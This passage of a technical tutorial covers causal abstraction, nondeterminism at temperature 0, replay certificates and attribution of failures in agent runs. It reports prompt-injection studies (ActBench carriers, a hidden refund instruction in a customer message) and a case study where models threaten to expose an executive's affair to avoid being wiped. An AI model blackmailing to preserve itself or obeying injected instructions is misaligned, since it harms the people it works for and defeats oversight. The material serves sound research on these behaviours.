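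For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is False because the first pair matches and the second does not. A researcher then overwrites the Y₁ neurons with the values they have for square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair does not match. Under the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the network should answer True. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and 531,441 ways to choose an input and the two inputs that supply the new values for Y₁ and Y₂. Geiger and colleagues wrote the network's weights by hand so that it passes all these tests.

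A trained network rarely matches an explanation on every test, so Geiger and colleagues also describe a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy. This is the proportion of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

A mechanism claim is the claim that one high-level explanation is faithful to both the toy system and the target, with a separate alignment for each.

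### When outputs are distributions

No explanation could meet this deterministic standard at a noisy refund desk, because it would have to match every run. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, instead require the distributions to match. For every allowed intervention that sets variables X to values x,

τ(Pr_L^(X←x)) = Pr_H^(ω(X←x)).

Pr_L^(X←x) is the distribution of the low-level system's states after an intervention sets X to x, and Pr_H is the corresponding distribution for the explanation. This definition builds on *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), which set out when two causal models consistently describe the same system at different levels of detail.

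In these models, all the randomness comes from outside inputs, like the ε in the earlier equations for the refund desk. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) drops those inputs and gives each variable a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. This suits agents whose random seeds nobody recorded.

The requirement to match after interventions matters as much here as in the deterministic case. The earlier explanation, in which the checker and the approver each err independently in 30% of runs, predicts wrongful refunds in 9% of runs. The real desk could have the same rate if the checker errs in 15% of runs and the approver, relying on its verdict, errs in 60% of those runs. If an experimenter then makes the checker err every time, the explanation predicts wrongful refunds in 30% of runs, but the real rate is 60%.

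*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) addresses the similar problem of replacing a simulation of many interacting agents with a simpler model. In its experiments, simpler models trained on data from interventions did better than those trained only on observations.

Exact equality of distributions is still too much to expect, so researchers measure the distance between them. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) defines the interventional consistency error as

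e(α) = max D_JS( α(P(Y | do(x))), P(Y′ | α(do(x))) ).

Here α is the abstraction, which translates both distributions and interventions, and Y′ is the high-level version of Y. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The maximum is over the interventions and outcomes the researcher has chosen to consider. For the refund desk, a simpler distance would be the difference between the predicted and actual rates of wrongful refunds. This difference is 0 when nobody intervenes and 0.3 when the checker always errs, so the worst-case error is 0.3.

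Besides the worst-case error, Beckers and colleagues define an expected error and the probability that the error exceeds some threshold. These three measures can differ widely. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, an explanation of a system that adds two numbers uses only multiples of ten and has an average error of 4.5. If it rounds each number down before adding, it is correct for 55% of sums and wrong by 10 for the other 45%, which a reader could not tell from the average alone.

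### What a low error can hide

An explanation can have low error and still be poor. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) points out that a model with only one possible state can have lower error than a more detailed model while carrying no information. For example, an explanation of the refund desk whose only outcome is "somebody dealt with the request" is never wrong. Researchers should therefore choose the quantity they want to explain before they compute any error.

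An alignment can also succeed because the maps between levels are complex, whatever the network computes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can align any neural network with any algorithm, so we would learn nothing about the network from a successful alignment. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store features linearly. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the maps' complexity against their accuracy without that restriction.

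*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. So linear maps look like a reasonable default for language models, but they remain an assumption about the target system. Anyone who claims a mechanism should say which maps they allowed before looking for an alignment.

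One high-level intervention also usually corresponds to many low-level ones. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F, which one could in principle do by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, though a normal heater wouldn't. They average over the low-level versions using an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each. "Make the approver stricter" can similarly be worded in countless ways. The worst case over all of them would include absurd wordings, so an average over wordings that people would really use seems more informative, provided the claim specifies them.

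Finally, two systems that closely resemble each other at the low level may not share an explanation. Beckers and colleagues show that an explanation can fit one system exactly and fit a near-copy badly, because distances at the low level may be unrelated to distances at the high level. For example, two checkers' messages might differ only by the word "not" but give opposite verdicts. Similarity between the agents' messages in the real system and those in the toy is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism claim.

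### A template for a transfer claim

A method claim needs five parts before anyone can test it. The right-hand column fills them in for the refund desk.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The procedure, the data it uses and the form of its answer | A program that reads the records of 1,000 runs and estimates how far wrongful refunds would fall if the checker never erred |
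| Source system | Where the method succeeded, and how anyone knew the right answer | The desk with hand-written rules and random errors, where half the requests are hard |
| Target system | The models, instructions, tools and sampling settings, the mix of inputs, and every known difference from the source | The desk where both agents are language models and 10% of requests are hard |
| Quantity explained | One run or a rate over many, which outcome, and which intervention | The fall in the rate of wrongful refunds when the experimenter replaces each checker verdict with the correct one |
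| Tolerated error | The distance, the limit, and whether the limit applies to the average or the worst case | At most 0.05, for hard and easy requests separately |

The claim is that the program, which gave correct answers for the scripted desk, will also estimate the fall in wrongful refunds at the language-model desk to within 0.05 for each type of request. The claim is false if the program estimates a fall of 0.20 for hard requests and the experimenter measures a fall of 0.08, with enough runs to rule out chance.

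The other two claims need small changes to the template. For a mechanism claim, the proposed high-level explanation replaces the method, and the claim must include how that explanation aligns with each system. For an action claim, the "method" entry is the exact change someone will make, including its wording, and the tolerated error applies to the predicted effect.

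## How to measure variation between runs and check that a run can be restored

A correct transfer claim about a noisy system can still fail its test by chance. In the example from the template, the program predicted that wrongful refunds on hard requests would fall by 0.20, and the experimenter measured a fall of 0.08. Before she rejects the claim, she needs to know how much her measurement would vary if she repeated the whole experiment. If her method resumes old runs partway through, she also needs to know that she has restored each run's actual state at that point.

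### Where the noise comes from

How much noise sampling adds depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score yᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T).

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. This probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, so at "temperature 0" the software picks the token with the highest score. The output should then be the same every time.

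Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times under these settings. A model's accuracy on a task differed by up to 15% between its best and worst runs. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of logical deduction questions, but wrote the same text all ten times on only 36.8%. On college mathematics, the figures were 50% and 0%. Longer outputs tended to vary more.

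Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to the order in which computers add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding them in that order gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which the computer rounds to 1,010.

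A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch. It splits long sums among its processor's cores, and the split can depend on the batch size. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from the new token.

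Thinking Machines Lab attributes variation between runs to the other requests that the server receives. No single user controls those requests, so for each user they are noise. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again. Many engineers had blamed cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that the usual operations in a language model's forward pass do not depend on which core finishes first.

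To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Only 80 of the responses were distinct, and all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

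Newer measurements suggest less variation than Atil and colleagues found. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that outputs at temperature 0 differed in wording about 1% to 7% of the time, and in meaning less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap comes from how variation was measured. If each run independently had a 7% chance of differing from the usual text, all ten runs would match only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). That doesn't explain the scores of 0%, so the models, tasks or servers probably differed too.

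Even rare differences add up when an agent takes many steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 1% chance of changing in meaning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. A difference in wording alone may also matter, since the next agent reads the words.

Tools and timing add noise that does not come from the model. The refund desk's purchase database may fail to respond, or another employee may have edited the record since the last run. If two requests arrive together and the daily budget covers only one refund, the outcome may depend on which request the approver finishes first.

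| Source of noise | How to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Set the temperature to 0, or fix the seed and the order in which the software uses random numbers | Temperature 0 changes how the agent behaves, and a seed only helps if the server respects it |
| Batch size | Use operations that ignore batch size, or process one request at a time on a private machine | In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short outputs took 42 seconds instead of 26 |
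| Tools | Replace live tools with simulated ones or recorded responses | Recorded responses run out as soon as the agent asks for something new |
| Timing | Make the agents take turns in a fixed order, and freeze the clock | Runs take longer, and errors that depend on timing disappear |

Researchers who run open models can remove the first two sources. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on Thinking Machines Lab's work, for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. A simpler option is to give up the optimisations that make serving fast. Atil and colleagues got identical outputs from a small Llama model on their own machines this way, and Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replay from a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Customers of a hosted model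 usually have neither option.

Removing noise can also change the system being studied. If the company's desk runs at a temperature of 1, an explanation of its behaviour at temperature 0 may not hold for the desk as it normally runs. For claims about rates, it is usually better to leave the noise in and measure it.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new instruction changes the rate of wrongful refunds. It runs the desk n times with the old instruction and n times with the new one. Let the true rates be p₁ and p₂. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the measured difference, which is its typical chance variation, is

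SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

Two conventions then determine n. At 5% significance, the company will announce a difference that does not exist in only 5% of experiments, which means ignoring measured differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. At 80% power, it will detect a real difference in 80% of experiments, which requires the true difference to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. So the true difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and

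n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To tell a 30% failure rate from a 40% one, the company needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 353 runs of each version. To tell 30% from 60%, it needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09 = 39.2, or 40 runs of each. The required number falls with the square of the difference, so tripling the difference cuts the number to a ninth. Telling 30% from 35% takes about 1,370 runs of each version.

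The same arithmetic applies to the experimenter who measured a fall of 0.08 instead of the predicted 0.20. The claim tolerated an error of 0.05, so it is false if the true fall is below 0.15. Her measurement is 0.07 below that limit, so a 95% confidence interval excludes the limit only if 1.96 standard errors are less than 0.07. If the measured rates were 40% before the change and 32% after it, she needs about 360 runs of hard requests in each condition. With 100 runs in each, the interval would extend from about −0.05 to 0.21, and the claim could still be true.

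These figures assume that every run is independent, but repeated runs of the same request are not, because some requests confuse the desk almost every time and others almost never do. If each version gets ten requests of its own, processes each one 35 times, and the outcomes of two runs on the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the number of runs has to be divided by 1 + (35 − 1) × 0.2 = 7.8. The 350 runs then carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add requests than to repeat each one more often, and to give both versions the same requests so that differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

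Runs from the same afternoon may also resemble each other because they share a server load or a version of the hosted model. Atil and colleagues repeated a mathematics test 20 times on each of two models and found that the accuracy scores did not follow a bell curve, but they do not say why. Alternating runs between the two versions being compared is a simple precaution, since any drift during the day then affects both.

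### A replay experiment

Replay means restoring a recorded intermediate state of a run and continuing from it. It can help answer a question about the middle of one particular run, where doing more runs does not help. For example, to find out whether the checker's message led to Tuesday's refund, an investigator could restore the desk to the moment before the approver read the message, change the message and let the approver continue. But if the restored desk differs from Tuesday's in some other way, she could mistake the effect of that difference for the effect of the message.

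Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether restored states behave like the originals. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which agents call tools to complete tasks, and wrote their own software to save and restore it. A script that knew the correct answers, not a language model, made every tool call and retried failed calls. The only noise came from the tools, which failed at random 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other.

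Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose 24 states by combining six task domains, two task sizes and two points in the run, one third and two thirds of the way through. They checked each snapshot with a hash, a short value computed from the saved data. Two snapshots with the same hash almost certainly contain the same data. The hash check looked reliable, since it detected all 45 small changes they made to test it.

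They then continued each state in several ways and compared the sequences of tool successes and failures. For each comparison, the table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the two sequences differed.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| The live run and a state rebuilt by repeating every earlier action | 0 | 0 |
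| The live run and a snapshot restored with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies of one snapshot, compared with each other | 0 | 0 |
| The live run and a snapshot restored with the position of the random stream | 0 | 0 |

The restored copies always agreed with each other but often disagreed with the run they came from, because the snapshot did not record how far the random-number generator had got through its sequence. A seed determines a long sequence of numbers, which the program uses in order. The live run had already used some of them by the time of the snapshot. Every restored copy started again from the first number, so the copies drew the same numbers as each other but different numbers from those the live run drew after the snapshot.

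Sharing a seed barely helped the restored snapshots match the live run. They differed from it in 38% of states at the lower tool-failure rate and 83% at the higher one, compared with about 45% and 84% expected for two unrelated sequences of tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the random number generator's position with each snapshot and restored it before continuing, all 24 states matched the live run at both rates.

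They also ran the experiment with the single fixed seed that the benchmark normally uses, and 18 and 24 states diverged. That seed produced only four different live runs across the 24 states, so they added runs with a separate seed for each state. They made the added runs the main result after seeing both sets of figures, which can be a reason for suspicion, but this choice made the problem look smaller.

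The final grades never differed in any condition, because the script kept trying until its calls succeeded, even after a few extra failures. Anyone who compared only the grades would have concluded that the snapshots worked perfectly. A language model might react differently to an extra error message, for example by giving up on the tool, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this. Their result shows that a snapshot can fail to reproduce a run without anyone noticing, but not how often this leads to a wrong explanation of an agent.

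Their repair also fixes only the omission they found. AgentCE-Bench can run several tasks at once from one shared list of random numbers, in which case timing decides which task gets which number. In AppWorld, a second simulated environment, they found that copying the saved database files back had no effect because the program was still using the versions in memory. The program gave no error message, and they discovered the problem only by comparing hashes.

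### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replay to explain an agent's behaviour should publish a replay certificate. This is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when the same fixed test procedure continues both. The reference must be the live run or a run rebuilt from the beginning, not another restored copy, because restored copies may all share the same mistake.

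At the refund desk, a certificate for exact replay would take five steps:

1. Write a script that will make the remaining decisions in every test run, and decide what rate of agreement is good enough.
2. Save the desk partway through a run, and let the script finish that run.
3. Restore the snapshot in a new process, change nothing, and let the script finish it again.
4. Compare every tool call and the final state, as well as whether the refund went out.
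5. Repeat this for many runs and report the rate of agreement, counting any restoration that crashed.

Perfect agreement in a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of disagreement is d, the chance that 24 independent replays all agree is (1 − d)²⁴. Setting this to 5% gives

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117.

With 24 agreements out of 24, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 12% using a one-sided 95% confidence bound, or 14% using a two-sided 95% interval. Lowering the one-sided bound to 1% takes 299 agreements in a row. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that their 24 states were not a random sample, so these bounds are only a guide to other states.

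How strict the restoration check must be depends on the question being studied. Exact replay requires the restored run to match the original step for step when both use the same random numbers. Equality of distributions is less demanding. The restored run may produce a refund where the original produced a refusal, as long as the rates of refunds and refusals agree over many continuations.

Equal distributions are enough to answer a question about rates, such as how often the approver pays after reading a certain message, but, as with Ann's aspirin, they do not settle a single case such as Tuesday's. Suppose the approver wrongly pays 30% of the time under the old instructions and 20% under new, stricter ones, and that each decision depends on a random number u between 0 and 1. In one version of the software, the approver pays if u is below 0.3 under the old instructions and below 0.2 under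 the new ones, so the new instructions would have stopped a third of the refunds paid under the old ones. Another version has the same rates and the same rule for the old instructions, but under the new ones the approver pays if u is above 0.8, so the new instructions would have stopped all of those refunds. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* shows that many such combinations of random inputs and rules can fit the same output distribution.

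To get a single answer about Tuesday, an investigator therefore has to recover the random numbers and know how the software used them. With a hosted model this may be impossible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model at a temperature of 1, and none of the four outputs they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. Four comparisons are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a seed did not guarantee a repeat on that service.

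Users of hosted models can still aim for equal distributions. The certificate should state a margin chosen in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and show that the difference between live and restored runs lies within it. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small experiment will often miss a real one. Showing that the difference is within the margin takes a lot of data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not run, a study with 864 continuations in each condition. Because continuations of the same task resemble each other, they expect these to provide only as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 points. A margin of 5 points would need about 1,500 independent continuations, unless pairing them reduces the noise.

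### Finding a known explanation in random data

Like the compiled networks, a random process can have a ground truth if its builder knows the probabilities. The correct explanation then describes what an ideal observer would believe about the process at each moment.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used hidden Markov models for this. A hidden Markov model moves at random among unobserved states and emits a token with each move. One of the paper's examples has three states, A, B and C. It emits 0 when it moves from A to B, 1 when it moves from B to C, and 0 or 1 with equal probability when it moves from C back to A.

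An observer who knows these rules can keep track of the probability of each state. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities the belief state, η. After the observer sees a token x, it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

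At first each state has a probability of one third. If the observer sees a 1, the process has moved either from B to C or from C to A, and the first move is twice as likely. The belief state is now one third A and two thirds C. If she then sees a 0, it becomes half A and half B. The next token is now equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start, but the observer has learned that the process is not in C. Two belief states can therefore give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

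Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the activations. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the network's activations. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the recovered pattern collapsed to a point. In a second process, many belief states share the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

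All the randomness in these experiments is in the text, which the network processes deterministically. The network's output never becomes part of its input, whereas it would in a run of several agents. Shai and colleagues only read the activations, so they did not show that the network uses the belief states it contains.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use belief states, moving from small trained transformers to six open language models. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov processes, written as letters such as F, Q and V. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. They then changed the part of the activations that held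 the belief state. In the later layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those that fit the inserted belief. Inserting a random belief did not move them towards the same target.

Probes also scored surprisingly well on most processes when the input had only short-range patterns or none, so the evidence is the difference in R² between the real sequences and these controls, not the high R² alone. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes with little randomness that the models could predict well. Since a belief state determines the next-token prediction, the interventions may have worked only through that prediction. The researchers could change belief information without changing the current prediction, but they have not established whether this affects the model's later predictions.

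Sequences of three letters are still very different from the messages that agents write. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a random process in ordinary prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. At each token, the process had a 95% chance of keeping the current direction and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea knew the active direction at every token and could calculate what an ideal observer would believe.

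A small transformer trained on this text tracked the hidden state less accurately than the networks trained on pure hidden Markov data. The best probe had an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess. Much of the probe's R² did not depend on the transformer learning the ring, because a probe on a second transformer, trained on text in which the process could jump to any of the other seven directions, had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents.

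Jerpelea found clearer evidence of the ring in how the first network arranged the eight states. A plot of their average activations showed a neat circle in the right order, but this could have been an artefact, because just after a switch the network may still hold traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbour, so the traces alone would make neighbours' averages more similar. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the circle disappeared from the plot, but a direct search for a circular pattern still found one. The true order fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders. In the two comparison networks, which had not learned from the ring, the true order ranked near the middle.

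## How to find the cause of an outcome when every rerun differs

The easiest way to explain a failed run is to read its transcript and name the step that went wrong. Researchers often give this job to a language model, which can label thousands of runs. The labels show what usually accompanies failure but not what causes it, however many transcripts the model labels.

### Labelling finished transcripts

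Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs for studying how agents respond to malicious content hidden in the material they work with. They asked which carrier (the route by which the content reaches the agent) leads to the most unsafe actions. Replies from services were the carrier in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked. A security team might conclude that it should guard that route first.

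But service replies were also the carrier in 225 of the 266 tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label (84.6%), so agents equally vulnerable to every carrier would have produced almost the same share. Attacks through service replies worked 58% of the time, compared with 56% for attacks through local sources such as files and stored memory. After adjustment for the types of attack and risky behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data do not show which carrier is more dangerous.

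Pakhomov and Nijkamp also looked for the moment in each run when the agent first encountered the malicious content. They found it in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones, so a comparison limited to those runs would have its own bias. They declared that the study could not answer the question, following rules they had set before looking at any outcomes.

Other researchers ask a judge, usually a language model, to find the step that caused each failure. The best-known test of such judges is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which annotators marked the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed. A judge that only reads the transcript has to guess how the corrected run would have gone, because that run never took place.

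Shah puts the best early accuracy on Who&When at about 14%. Deng and colleagues did little better when they had each of three recent models judge the whole transcript at once, finding the exact step in 15% to 18% of runs. Their own method found it in 49% to 53%. It first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious content backwards and forwards through that map. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The method correctly chose step 16.

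The new method improves on the plain judge mostly by locating the step more precisely. If an answer within three steps of the marked one counts as correct, the plain judge scores 61% to 73% and the new method 69% to 72%. Reading a run is therefore a reasonable way to find the part worth testing with an experiment.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which has 12,326 failed runs. It creates these failures by replaying successful runs exactly up to some step and then injecting an error, so the cause of each failure is known. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step 76% to 80% of the time, and the plain judge found it 68% to 72% of the time.

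However, a planted error can be easier to spot than a natural one. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier to score each step using only that step's text. The classifier found the faulty step in all 311 of the benchmark's text runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found it in 58.8%. The agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs, another clue left by the injection.

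Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, without changing the error. The fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. The fine-tuned judges had evidently learned to look for where the reasoning stops. Models without this training relied on this cue much less, which is some reassurance about Deng and colleagues' method, although Xu and Gao did not test that method.

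They also compared planted and natural failures on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. A classifier that read only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Some of the classifier's gap may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from agentic tasks. Among agentic tasks alone, the gap shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and its uncertainty interval included zero. Still, anyone who claims that a judge's accuracy transfers from planted to natural failures needs to test the judge on natural ones.

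### Resampling a chain of thought

Resampling replaces the judge's guess with an experiment. Macar and colleagues give an example in which a model decided whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time. But the earlier reasoning had already settled the matter, and the sentence's own effect was minuscule. Someone reading the transcript could easily mistake that sentence for the decision.

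In the main case study, a model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant. Alex reads emails showing that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models then threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which makes self-preservation look like the motive.

Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. From every sentence in each chain, they generated 100 continuations. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Following the approach of an earlier paper on resampling, *Thought Anchors* (2025), they measured each sentence's importance as

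importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

Sᵢ is the original sentence, and Tᵢ is the one the model wrote in its place. The symbol ≉ means that only replacements with a different meaning count. A is the outcome when the original sentence stays, A′ is the outcome after such a replacement, and D_KL is the KL divergence between the distributions of A and A′.

This measure has a weakness. A model that loses a sentence may write the same idea two sentences later, in which case the outcome hardly changes even if the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured a sentence's resilience, which is how many times they had to remove its content before it stayed away:

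1. Resample the chain of thought from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the count and repeat from the new sentence.
4. Otherwise stop. The count is the resilience.

A stricter measure, importance++, uses only the continuations in which the removed sentence's idea never comes back. The ordinary measure had given all kinds of sentence similar scores, but with the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out, such as a decision to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, about equally likely, a divergence of that size would mean a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in their probabilities.

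Macar and colleagues suggest that the models wrote these sentences as rationalisations. They call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation played no part. Their caution is justified because the experiment removed the model's statements about survival but kept the emails about the wipe in the prompt for every continuation, and that threat might have led to the statements.

### Why handwritten edits can mislead

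A researcher can insert a different sentence instead of waiting for the model to write one. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. Some were handwritten, and others came from the reasoning of another model or of the same model in a different run. The researchers compared these with sentences the model could have written itself at that point. They found each of those by sampling many possible next sentences and keeping one with the intended meaning.

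The borrowed and handwritten sentences mostly had effects close to zero on the final outcome. Sentences that the model had produced in context had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of those sampled in context.

The immediate changes of plan differed less, at 64.7% and 67.4%. So the handwritten sentences often changed the next few words, but the change may not have lasted. Macar and colleagues think that an incongruous sentence takes the model outside its usual range of text and that the model then corrects it. Alternatively, a sentence sampled in context may be a more relevant objection. Either way, a weak effect from a handwritten edit is poor evidence that the idea in the edit doesn't matter.

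The same applies to messages between agents. If an investigator rewrites the checker's message in words the checker would never use, the approver may disregard it, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the approver does not depend on the checker. A better test would be to sample many messages from the checker and use one with the opposite verdict.

Another experiment shows that a cause need not lie in any single step. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint misled the model, and for each one a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so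 on.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were copied, and no single sentence carried the hint's influence. Hinted models also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less frequently. If an agent's instructions slightly bias every step in this way, a method that has to attribute the outcome to a single step will miss the cause.

### Resampling a step in an agent's run

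Shah's Causal Agent Replay applies resampling to whole agent runs, including their tool calls. It treats a run as a structural causal model:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

The agent starts in state s₀. At step k it draws an action aₖ from the probabilities its language model gives in the current context, and a tool returns the result oₖ. The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1 from a function that the user supplies. For the refund desk, y could be 1 for a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise.

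The method has five interventions, all of which leave the steps before k as they were:

| Intervention at step k | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Draw the action again from the same model in the same context | Ask the checker for a new verdict |
| Force a particular action | Make the checker refuse the request |
| Replace a tool's result | Change the purchase date that the database returned |
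| Edit the context | Delete a misleading sentence from the customer's message |
| Change the model from this step onwards | Replace the model behind the checker and the approver |

The run then continues many times from the changed step, and the intervention's effect is the change in the probability of the bad outcome. The first intervention, resampling, changes only the chance element, so Shah uses it to measure how much the outcome depended on each step.

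Suppose the noisy refund desk has just paid a wrongful refund, so both agents erred in this run. Suppose also that, before the checker starts, a language model writes a one-line archive summary that neither agent reads. If the investigator resamples the approver, the checker's mistake stays in place and the approver errs again 30% of the time. The probability of a wrongful refund falls from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. If she resamples the checker, the approver also has to decide again. Both err in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of continuations, so the effect is 0.91.

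Resampling the archive summary also has an effect of 0.91, although the summary is irrelevant, because it reruns every later step, including those where the two mistakes that mattered occurred. In a noisy system, the effect of resampling an early step always includes the effect of changes in later steps, so the largest effect does not necessarily identify the cause.

Shah chooses the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. Resampling after that step no longer prevents the failure. In one of his examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to obey, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. This method correctly identifies the decision to obey, rather than the tool call or the confirmation, because it is the latest step at which resampling could still have stopped the refund.

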